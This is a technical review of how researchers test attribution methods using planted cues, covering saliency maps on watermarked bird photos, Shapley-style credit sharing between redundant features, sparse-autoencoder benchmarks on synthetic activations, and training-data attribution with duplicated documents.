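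Networks trained without marks can't replace this control, because the mark is unfamiliar to them. For Integrated Gradients, their RIW on marked images was 2.38, compared with 1.85 for the confounded networks. A tester who used the networks trained without marks as the baseline would conclude that learning the shortcut had reduced the credit given to the mark.

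## What is the correct attribution when two cues carry the same information?

Suppose a coloured frame and a corner symbol both always match an image's label. A saliency map that gives each cue half the credit is correct by one standard, but by other standards neither cue should get any credit, or one should get all of it. Evaluators therefore have to choose a standard before they can score a map.

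### Dividing accuracy between two cues

With two equally common labels, guessing is right half the time. If cues A and B are perfect duplicates, either one alone raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If we credit each cue with the accuracy it adds on its own, each gets 0.5, and the credits sum to twice the gain from using both. If we instead credit each cue with the accuracy lost by removing it, each gets 0, because the other cue still gives the answer.

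The Shapley value, the rule from game theory mentioned earlier, averages over the orders in which the cues could be added. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. In general,

value of A = ½[a(A) − a(∅)] + ½[a(A,B) − a(B)],

where a(·) is the best accuracy possible with the cues in brackets, and ∅ means neither. The two values always add up to the total gain.

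The same calculation works for cues that are right 90% and 80% of the time, where the best accuracy with both is 0.9:

| Credit | Perfect duplicates: A | Perfect duplicates: B | A right 90% of the time | B right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the cue alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Loss from removing it | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

These values also depend on measuring performance by accuracy. The three datasets built earlier from these two cues have the same accuracies, but they divide differently when performance is measured in bits of information about the label:

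| | Never wrong together | Independent errors | B wrong whenever A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A (bits) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Loss from removing B (bits) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value of A (bits) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Shapley value of B (bits) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

B's Shapley share is 37.5% by accuracy, but between 27% and 33% by information, so an evaluation should say which measure it uses.

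### The answer for a particular model

All of these values assume the best possible classifier for each set of cues, so they depend only on the data, not on what a trained network has learned. If a network uses only A, an attribution map that gives B half the credit is wrong for that network.

The three models from the section on interventions show how much the answer can vary. All of them follow A when perfect duplicates disagree, but one ignores B, one computes 3A + B, and one uses B only as a backup. The table gives each model's Shapley values, with A's first:

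| Model | Accuracy, absent cues left blank | Accuracy, absent cues randomised | Score on a "heads" image, absent cues left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-only | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Weighted | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 | 3 and 1 |
| Backup | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

An equal split is never right for the A-only model. For the other two models, the answer depends on whether the tester blanks or randomises the absent cue, and whether they count correct labels or measure scores.

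A tester can also replace an absent cue with values that normally accompany the remaining cues. When A and B are perfect duplicates, B determines A, so this method fills A back in correctly. Each cue is then credited with 0.25, even if the model uses only A and takes no information from B. Chen and colleagues call this version "true to the data".

### Forcing a network to use the planted cue

Zhou and colleagues largely avoid the problem by making one cue useless. They collected 1,200 photographs from Flickr for each of several bird species that a network tends to confuse, such as common terns and Forster's terns. They randomly flipped labels as described earlier, keeping each with probability r, and then planted a cue that always matched the new label. At r = 0.5 the bird carries no information about the label, so a network can be accurate only by using the planted cue. At r = 1 the bird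 and the planted cue are duplicates.

They used five manipulations to imitate flaws that could get into a real dataset:

- blurring everything outside a central circle;
- darkening the centre;
- shifting the colours in a stripe;
- replacing random pixels in a stripe with noise;
- writing "IMG" and four random digits somewhere inside a rectangle.

Zhou and colleagues manipulated only one of the two classes, so in the other class's photographs the informative pixels are the ones where the mark would have been. They therefore score maps on the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the manipulations in use could have changed, whatever the image's class. For the watermark, this is the whole rectangle, in both marked and unmarked photographs. The score is the sum of the absolute credit inside the region divided by the sum over the whole image. At r = 0.5, an accurate network's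 map should score close to 1, however small the region. A map with random values would score about the fraction of the image that the region covers.

This standard is sound for marked photographs but may be too strict for unmarked ones. The dataset only puts watermarks in the rectangle, but a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it would probably also react to a watermark elsewhere. Its output for an unmarked photograph would then depend on there being no watermark anywhere in the image, and some credit outside the rectangle could be correct by model-level truth. A tester could check this by pasting watermarks outside the rectangle and seeing whether the output changes.

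### Results when the bird is uninformative

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from random weights at r = 0.5, each on a random pair of similar species and a random manipulation. They evaluated the 70% of networks that were more than 95% accurate. Each pair has 200 test photographs, so a network that ignored the manipulation would have almost no chance of reaching that accuracy.

The methods tested were Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which hides patches of an image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. None of them consistently put nearly all the credit in the region that contained the information about the label. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the credit in regions that covered 40% of the image. On average, a pixel inside the region got about 3.3 times as much credit as one outside, but almost a third of the credit went to pixels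 that carried no information about the label.

The maps often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark when it is there and outputs "negative" by default otherwise. Methods such as LIME can also hide an existing watermark more easily than create a missing one. Someone inspecting the map for a negative output may then conclude that the network used the bird.

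They also scored the maps at intermediate stages of training. A network must be using the manipulation more as its accuracy rises, so the region's share of credit should rise too. This trend was most consistent for SHAP with watermarks, and weak or noisy for other combinations.

The visibility experiment kept the region fixed and varied only how conspicuous the manipulation was. For example, the watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, and the chance that noise replaced a pixel ranged from 2% to 10%. The experiment used five levels for each setting and 100 networks in all. The correct share is close to 1 at every level, so the rise with visibility mentioned earlier for SHAP on watermarks is an error by this standard. None of the methods reliably found the faint manipulations, which a person is most likely to miss.

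### Why the planted cue is owed at least 1.5 − r

At higher values of r, the bird also predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues point out that there is then no standard way to divide the credit, and they use the Shapley value to set a lower limit on the planted cue's share.

Let p be the network's accuracy. Guessing gives 0.5. The planted cue always matches the label, so they set the accuracy with that cue alone at p, the same as with everything available. The bird alone gives at most r. The formula for two cues then gives

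planted cue ≥ ½[(p − 0.5) + (p − r)]

bird ≤ ½[(r − 0.5) + (p − p)].

The total gain is p − 0.5. Dividing the first line by this total gives the planted cue a share of at least (2p − r − 0.5)/(2p − 1), which is 1.5 − r for a perfect network. At r = 0.9, the cue contributes at least 0.3 and the bird at most 0.2, so the cue's share is at least 60%. At r = 1, the minimum share is 50%, which is the equal split for perfect duplicates.

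The limit is lower than their own definitions require. To calculate accuracy from the bird alone, they compare the network's answer for one image with the label of another image that has the same bird features. A perfect network's answer matches the bird's original species with probability r, and so does the second image's label. The answer and the label therefore agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is below r except at r = 0.5 and r = 1. This raises the planted cue's minimum share to 1.5 − r² − (1 − r)².

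Changing the bird and the planted cue separately gives another answer. As long as r is below 1, the data contain every combination of species and planted cue, and a perfect network always follows the cue. Its labels therefore don't depend on the bird at all:

| r | 1.5 − r | Minimum by their full definition | Share when the tester changes each cue separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
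| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Depends on the network |

At r = 1, a network that doesn't use the watermark can be perfectly accurate, and a correct model-level map of that network would assign the watermark no attribution. The Shapley limit requires the watermark to get at least half of the attribution, because it assigns the watermark an accuracy of p even when the network doesn't use it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is counter-intuitive and leave open whether the definition is reasonable.

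### Results when the bird is informative

Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks with r set to 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1. Half were trained on pairs of similar species and half on pairs of distinct ones, such as a common tern and a fish crow. All were more than 95% accurate. Even at r = 0.9, a network that recognised every bird but ignored the planted cue would have less than a 1% chance of scoring 95% or more on 200 photographs. Such high accuracy is therefore good evidence that a network used the planted cue if r was 0.9 or lower, but not if r was 1.

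For watermarks, SHAP's share of credit fell clearly as r rose. Gradient stayed close to the range allowed by the limit, but only on images with a watermark. Neither pattern appeared with the other manipulations. Results for similar and distinct bird species also did not differ clearly, although distinct species should be easier for a network to use.

These results are harder to interpret than those at r = 0.5. A falling share fits the Shapley calculation, but a constant share near 1 would fit a network whose labels always follow the planted cue. A share below the limit isn't always an error, because a saliency map divides up the network's score. Even if the network's label follows the watermark on every image, the bird can still raise or lower the score, as B does in the weighted model. To check for this, the tester would have to swap the birds and measure how much the scores change.

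At r = 0.5, training does not reward the network for using the bird, so this ambiguity is much smaller. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method in this way before using it on a real model, by training models that must use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it.

### Articles in beer reviews

They applied the same idea to 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Any one article is therefore enough to identify the label, so the articles are perfect duplicates of one another. If a review has ten, each has a Shapley value of 0.05, and the label can still be identified after removing any one. Scoring all the articles together avoids having to decide which one the model used.

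The first type of model they tested has an attention mechanism, which assigns weights to the words when combining them. It was more than 97% accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, got only 10.3% of the attention on average over eleven training runs. In another version of the data, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were all set to one article chosen at random. When the second half was informative, its articles got 12.0% of the attention and those in the first half got 12.6%.

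The model may have used the articles even though it paid them little attention. Its earlier layers mix information from neighbouring words, so attention to "beer" might partly be attention to the "the" before it. Readers therefore can't treat the attention weights as credit for individual words.

The other models first select a set of words, called a rationale, and classify the review from those words alone. Most of them selected the articles almost perfectly when every article was informative. When half were uninformative, the rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but some included uninformative ones and missed informative ones. The version trained by reinforcement learning did this more often. The classifier receives only the selected words, so a single informative article is enough for high accuracy, and training does little to discourage selecting superfluous ones.

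### Crediting only unique information

Several recent papers plant correlated features in numerical data and start from different ideas of importance. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, credit a feature only for information about a model's output that a chosen set of related features lacks. Let U be the information that the feature adds to the related ones, and J the information in all of them together. The score is

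2U/(U + J),

which runs from 0 for a redundant feature to 1 for a feature whose related features are uninformative by themselves.

In their simplest test, the output is X₁ + 0.5X₃ plus noise with a variance of 0.25. X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁ with an adjustable correlation and has no effect of its own on the output. X₁, X₃ and the noise are independent, and X₁ and X₃ have a variance of 1. Working through the formulas for this construction gives:

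| Correlation of copy and original | Information in the copy alone (bits) | Information the original adds to the copy (bits) | Score of the original | Copy's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

(The last column divides only the information that X₁ and X₂ carry, leaving X₃ out.)

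The copy's score is 0 at every correlation, as intended, because the copy never adds anything to the original. But the score of the original, X₁, also falls as the copy improves, and it reaches 0 when the two are identical, even though X₁ is the only one of the two that affects the output. Sengupta and colleagues note that statistical dependence alone can't identify which of two identical features is the original. That requires outside information or a rule that treats the two differently.

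They then tested larger numbers of copies in simulated household electricity data. The target depends mainly on base load, but also on heating and cooling, the fridge and solar power. They added 5, 10, 20 or 40 slightly noisy copies of base load and checked whether the ranking of the four original features changed. With their score, about 1.4 of the six possible feature pairs changed order on average for 5 to 20 copies, and 1.6 for 40. With ordinary mutual information, no pairs changed order for 5 copies, but about four did for 10 or more.

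The result for mutual information is odd, because mutual information compares each feature with the output separately. Adding copies of base load can't change it unless something else also changes, such as the model's output or the estimation error. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of redundancy on the two measures.

A further comparison on the same kind of data had the four original features, correlated stand-ins for them, and unrelated noise features. The table gives averages over ten runs:

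| Method | Credit to the stand-ins | Original features among the top four | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique information (MCIR) | 1.3% | 83% | 0.66 |
| Loss after retraining without the feature | 0.9% | 78% | 0.48 |
| Shapley value of explained variance (estimated) | 66.1% | 38% | 0.68 |

The deletion score measures how quickly predictions get worse as features are removed in order of importance, and higher is better. The Shapley estimate gave two thirds of the credit to stand-ins and still had the highest deletion score, although its lead over MCIR was well within the variation between runs. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that a method has found the features that generated the data. Sengupta and colleagues say the disagreements between methods don't show that any one definition is intrinsically correct.

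### Sharing credit for a forecast

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) defines importance as a Shapley share of the reduction in a forecasting model's error. It treats each feature at each past time step as a separate player, so one feature over 24 steps makes 24 players. In the redundancy test, two features are equally noisy copies of a hidden signal that determines the target, and six more are noise.

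They first measured the pair's joint value, which is how much the error grows when both copies are removed. They then calculated how much of this value each method credited to the pair, over ten runs:

| Correlation between the copies | Shapley | Removing one value at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% ± 8 | 50% ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109% ± 10 | 42% ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72% ± 47 | 84% ± 32 |

Zhao and colleagues don't retrain the model after removing a cue, so at a correlation of 0.98 their removal result need not be near 0%, as it is in the calculation for perfect duplicates. Suppose the model has learned to average the two copies. Replacing one with its mean, zero, halves the prediction and adds a quarter of the squared error that removing both would add. The removal scores for the two copies therefore sum to 50%. The Shapley value averages this quarter with the three quarters gained by restoring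 a copy when the other is absent, so each copy gets half and the pair gets 100%. If the model used only one copy, either method would give that copy nearly all the credit.

The attribution also depends on how the players are defined. When Zhao and colleagues treated each whole feature as one player, the pair's exact Shapley values summed to 347% ± 124 of its joint value and were split unevenly between the copies. Shapley values must add up to the total for all players, but any group's share of that total can change when the players are defined differently. Removing a feature's entire history while keeping its near-copy also gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data.

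As with MCIR, deletion tests don't settle which method is better. In 27 runs on real forecasting data, the Shapley ranking beat the ranking from removing one value at a time in 26 runs when deleted values were replaced by their averages, but in only 11 when they were replaced by estimates based on the remaining values. Such estimates can restore much of what a redundant value contributed, so the two tests favor different rankings.

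### Taking the minimum instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti (2026) argue in *MinShap* that averaging is the wrong operation for finding which features can be dropped. In their example, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the target Y is X₃ plus noise. X₁ and each noise term have variance 1, so X₃ has a correlation of 0.58 with X₁ and 0.82 with X₂. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about Y.

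The Shapley values, in units of explained variance, are nevertheless 0.33 for X₁, 0.83 for X₂ and 1.83 for X₃. X₁ and X₂ get credit from the orders in which they come before X₃. Taking each feature's smallest contribution over all orders gives 0, 0 and 1, which correctly identifies X₃ as the only feature needed. For cues A and B, which are right 90% and 80% of the time, the smallest contributions are 0.1 and 0, the same as the losses from removing each cue.

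The method relies on what Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity: if a feature adds nothing to one set of features, it must also add nothing to any larger set that contains the first. Planted cues can easily break this condition. Each bit of an XOR cue is useless alone, so its minimum is 0, although both bits are needed. A suppressor, such as the wall pixel in the earlier example, helps only in combination with another feature, so the minimum would also mark it as redundant.

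Their proof that the condition holds for predictive accuracy also assumes that the target doesn't influence the features. In many testbeds the target does influence them, because the builder chooses the label first and plants the cue to match. Builders who use predictive accuracy should therefore check that the condition holds in their own data.

### Should duplicate cues share the credit?

The main argument for sharing is that the data give no reason to favour one perfect duplicate over the other. An equal split treats them alike, and the credit adds up to the whole gain. It also shows a researcher every informative cue, as Chen and colleagues' cancer biologist would want. However, each cue's share depends on the number of copies. A gets half the credit if it has one duplicate but only a tenth if it has nine, although it is equally useful in both cases. The number of copies can be arbitrary,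 for example when a large watermark is divided into pixels. Treating each planted cue as a single player avoids this, at least for cues that the builder knows about.

Crediting only unique information suits someone deciding which measurements to stop collecting, such as a redundant medical test that costs money and adds nothing. But perfect duplicates both get zero credit, and dropping both would lose all their information about the label, so the user has to drop one at a time and recalculate after each. Giving duplicates zero credit also makes this rule a poor way to find shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues describe a cancer centre whose X-rays carry a timestamp, which a network could use to predict cancer. If the centre also added its logo to the same images, each mark would be redundant given the other, and neither would get any credit.

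Crediting only the cues a model actually uses is best for predicting what that model will do when a cue changes. If the network uses only the logo, removing the timestamp from new X-rays won't affect its answers. But measuring use requires interventions, which can create unfamiliar inputs and, as the three models show, can give different results. Knowing what one network uses is also not enough to repair the dataset. If the hospital removed only the logo and retrained, the new network could learn the timestamp instead. Before retraining, the hospital needs the data-level attribution, which credits both marks.

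Testers who score saliency maps on perfect duplicates usually want to know how much the network used each cue, so they should intervene on each cue, measure the effect on that network, and compare the map with the result. If the two cues are the only information about the label and the network is accurate, their regions together should get nearly all the credit, whether the standard is an equal split or the network's actual use. Testers can therefore score this total before intervening, and need the intervention only to score how the map divides credit between the cues.

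## Can the same controls be applied to features inside language models?

The activations of a language model can carry correlated properties, just as photographs do. When a model processes a French recipe, its activations may represent both "French" and "cooking". Researchers call such properties features. Many assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a strength. Because directions can overlap slightly, a model can represent more features than there are numbers in an activation, which is called superposition.

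Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate these features. An SAE is a small network that converts an activation into a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction per active latent. Training reduces the rebuilding error while keeping few latents active. Ideally, each latent represents one feature.

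Nobody can check this directly on a real language model, because the model learns its features in training and no list of them exists. A researcher can label texts as French and look for a latent that correlates with the label, but the model may represent "French" as several features or none. Researchers have to generate the activations themselves to know the true features.

### Two planted features and one latent

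Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, generated activations from two features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE that had only one latent. The first feature was present in 25% of activations. When the second appeared independently of the first, the latent matched the first feature. They then made the second appear in 20% of activations that had the first and 10% of those that didn't, a correlation of only 0.13. The latent's direction then included some of the second feature, unless the penalty on active latents was high. When they swapped the two rates, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a higher penalty didn't help. They call this mixing "hedging".

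Mixing reduces the rebuilding error. Suppose the first feature is present alone in 30% of activations, both are present in 10%, and the rest are empty. If the latent's direction is at an angle θ from the first feature towards the second, the expected squared error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

This is 0.100 for a latent that tracks the first feature exactly but 0.070 for one at an angle of 17 degrees, so training favors the latent that gets the feature wrong.

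With two latents, the SAE recovered both of the correlated features. But if the features were perfect duplicates, always appearing together at the same strength, every non-empty activation would be the same sum of their two directions, and no SAE of any size could recover the directions separately.

Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on real language models. They added 64 latents to each SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. The movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested.

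### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, scale this approach up to 16,384 planted features in activations of 768 numbers. The generator works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction of length 1 for each feature, and adjust the directions slightly to reduce overlap. On average, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.15.
2. Give each feature a firing probability pᵢ, from 0.4 for the most common to 0.0005 for the rarest.
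3. For each activation, draw a normally distributed value for every feature, with correlations between features. A feature fires if its value exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ).
4. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. Each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of the four can fire at a time. (The generator raises the probabilities in step 3 to compensate, though only approximately.)
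5. Draw a strength for each firing feature, averaging between 4 and 5, and scale each child's strength by its parent's.
6. Multiply each direction by its strength and add them up, together with a small constant vector.

There are 134 million pairs of features, so setting each correlation by hand isn't practical. Instead, the generator builds the correlation matrix for step 3 from a smaller table F:

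Σ = FFᵀ + diag(δ).

Each feature has a row of r numbers in F, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The δ values bring each feature's variance up to 1. Features with similar rows tend to fire together. The standard settings are r = 25 and s = 0.1.

These settings produce weak correlations. The correlation between two features' normal values is the dot product of their rows, which has a standard deviation of s²√r, or 0.05. Increasing s strengthens the correlations only until s reaches about 0.125. Beyond that, some δ values would become negative, and the generator prevents this by shrinking all of F, which cancels the increase. The standard deviation of the correlations therefore can't exceed about 0.08 when r is 25.

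Turning the values into firings weakens the correlations further. For two features that each fire 1% of the time, an underlying correlation of 0.08 becomes a correlation of 0.007 between firings, although they still fire together 1.7 times as often as independent features would. The hierarchy produces much stronger correlations. The correlation between a parent and a child that fires a quarter as often is about 0.5. A builder who wants near-duplicates could give two features the same row in F, with entries whose squares sum to 0.95, and leave them out of the hierarchy.

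### How well do SAEs recover the planted features?

The benchmark measures recovery in two main ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's firings that the latent detects.

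Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for real models are probably too small as well. Matryoshka SAEs, which also have to reconstruct the activation from only their first latents, had the best F1, about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true firings as labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs didn't separate as well. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations most accurately but recovered the features poorly, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence of good recovery.

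Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then increased s from 0 to 0.25 while keeping about 25 latents active. Reconstruction improved for every type except Matryoshka, F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear pattern. This fits the hedging explanation, since mixing correlated features reduces the error but makes the latents worse detectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that superposition and the hierarchy masked the effect of correlation. The correlations were also weak throughout and hardly changed over the upper half of the range, which probably contributed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how SAEs handle nearly duplicate features.

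They also varied r from 1 to 100, at s = 0.075, and found almost no effect. They interpret r as changing the pattern of correlations but not their strength. But by the formula above, the typical correlation also rises from 0.006 to 0.056, so this experiment varied both pattern and strength.

### The spurious correlation removal test

Without true features, researchers compare SAEs for real models using indirect scores, many of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. One of these, spurious correlation removal (SCR), uses duplicate cues. It has six steps:

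1. Choose a target property, such as profession, and a second property, such as gender.
2. Keep only examples in which the two match, such as male doctors and female nurses.
3. Train a linear probe on these examples to predict profession. Either property is enough, so the probe may learn gender instead.
4. Find the N latents whose average activation differs most between men and women. The standard N is 10.
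5. Set those latents to zero and test the probe on a balanced set, in which profession and gender are unrelated.
6. Compare the result with a second probe, trained on examples without the correlation.

The score is the share of the accuracy gap that removing the latents closes:

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of second probe − accuracy before).

If the biased probe scores 60%, the second probe 90%, and the biased probe 75% after the removal, the score is 0.5. The score depends partly on which cue the biased probe learned. If it mostly learned profession, the gap between its original accuracy and the second probe's is small, so a small error in any of the accuracies changes the score a lot.

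*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests SCR and two other SAEBench scores against the known features planted in SynthSAEBench activations. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five architectures and seven sparsity levels. For SCR, he replaced profession and gender with a pair of labels, each true when one planted feature fires or when either of two does. The labels in a pair used features from different trees so that each could be true without the other. He required each of the four combinations of true and false to occur at least 100 times in 60,000 activations, which gave 9 to 12 pairs in each of three random draws.

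He then compared how SCR and MCC ranked the SAEs, using a rank correlation that is +1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The table also includes targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether removing latents damages the probe for one class more than the probes for similar classes:

| Score | 10 latents removed | 100 latents removed | 500 latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
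| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

With 500 latents removed, SCR tends to rank better SAEs lower. Even at the standard setting, it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true directions and firings, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The fixed N may be part of the cause. In a perfect SAE, one or two latents carry the second property, so removing ten also removes latents that the probe may need for the target. A worse SAE spreads the property over many latents, so removing more of them could help. Chanin doesn't test this explanation, but a tester could by removing only the latents that match the planted feature.

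Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the generator with different firing rates or strengths. The rank correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, and he thinks noise in the choice of tasks can't explain so wide a range. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. The results from the 35 SAEs are therefore much stronger evidence.

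The problems also appear in SAEs for a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. At the standard setting, SCR fell during training for two of four SAEs. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell during training, as if the SAEs were getting worse.

The third score, sparse probing, measures how accurately a probe can detect a property from only k latents. It did better. For single planted features among the 4,096 most common, its rank correlation with MCC was between +0.49 and +0.76, depending on k. But at k = 16 nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also does not depend on the directions that an SAE uses to rebuild activations. When Chanin shuffled these directions among the latents of a Gemma SAE, sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857, while SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. SCR therefore detects a fault that sparse probing misses,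 even though it ranks working SAEs unreliably.

### What planted activations leave out

The builder of an image testbed knows which cues were planted but not how a trained network will represent them. In SynthSAEBench, the builder knows every feature's direction, strength and firings, but the activations come from a formula rather than a network trained on a task, so there is no label to predict and no choice between cues. It can show whether an SAE separates two correlated features, but not which of them a model would rely on. SCR does include duplicate cues that a predictor can rely on, but that predictor is a linear probe applied to activations that are already fixed.

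Planted activations represent every feature as a direction, which a real trained network may not do. Training can also make one of two duplicate features less decodable, as it did with shape in Hermann and Lampinen's networks. A generator that adds both features at full strength can't reproduce this effect.

A tester could combine the two approaches by training a network on coloured digits and then training an SAE on its activations. The true directions would be unknown, so the tester couldn't compute MCC, but could still compute F1 against the known colours and digits. They could also set a latent to zero and measure how the network's answer changes.

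### Planted duplicates among training documents

Training-data attribution gives each training example a share of the credit for a model's output. It is usually meant to predict how the output would change if that example had been left out of training. As with duplicate cues, if either of two documents is enough for a model to learn a fact, the model will still learn it when one is removed, but not when both are.

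Many methods can't represent this. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) point out that gradient-based methods and methods that compare a model's representations both implicitly assume that the effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' effects. Here, removing either document alone has an effect of 0, but removing both has an effect of 1. The least-squares additive fit to these three removals gives each document an effect of 1/3, so it predicts 1/3 instead of 0 for removing one document and 2/3 instead of 1 for removing both.

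In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test called CATT that controls the number of duplicates. In its simpler task, they taught a language model made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. The function names and values were new tokens, so the model could learn the facts only from the planted documents. For each of 50 functions, another language model wrote between 1 and 50 documents in seven styles, such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet. The duplicates for a function state the same fact in different words. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so adding duplicates doesn't change the existing documents.

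For a fact with N documents, the test measures what share of them appear in a method's top N results. Random ranking would find 2% for any N. As N rose from 1 to 50, the share found by two gradient-based methods fell, from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. The total number of documents also grew, but adding more facts with N fixed had a weaker effect, so corpus size alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

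Yu and colleagues also added distractors, which have the same wording as the test question and end in the same value but name a different function. TRAK's share then fell to almost zero at every N.

They trace the failures to two causes. Standard methods average over all the words in a document, although only a few state the fact. The usual training loss also gives little weight to words the model already predicts confidently. The gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct word, and this factor falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.001 at p = 0.999. Repeating a fact presumably raises p, which would make the documents that teach it harder to find. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and kept only each document's ten highest-scoring words. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the share found by a simple gradient comparison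 from 1% to 100%.

This standard counts a document as correct if it states the fact, so it measures what the documents contain. It doesn't show which of the 50 the model learned most from. Each function has a unique name, so a keyword search also did well without examining the model. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a method has traced anything in the model.

Retraining gives more direct evidence. Using an existing set of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Removing the documents as a group avoids the problem that one duplicate can replace another. When they removed the most documents, accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with the original version of TRAK and by 40% with a version without the confidence factor.
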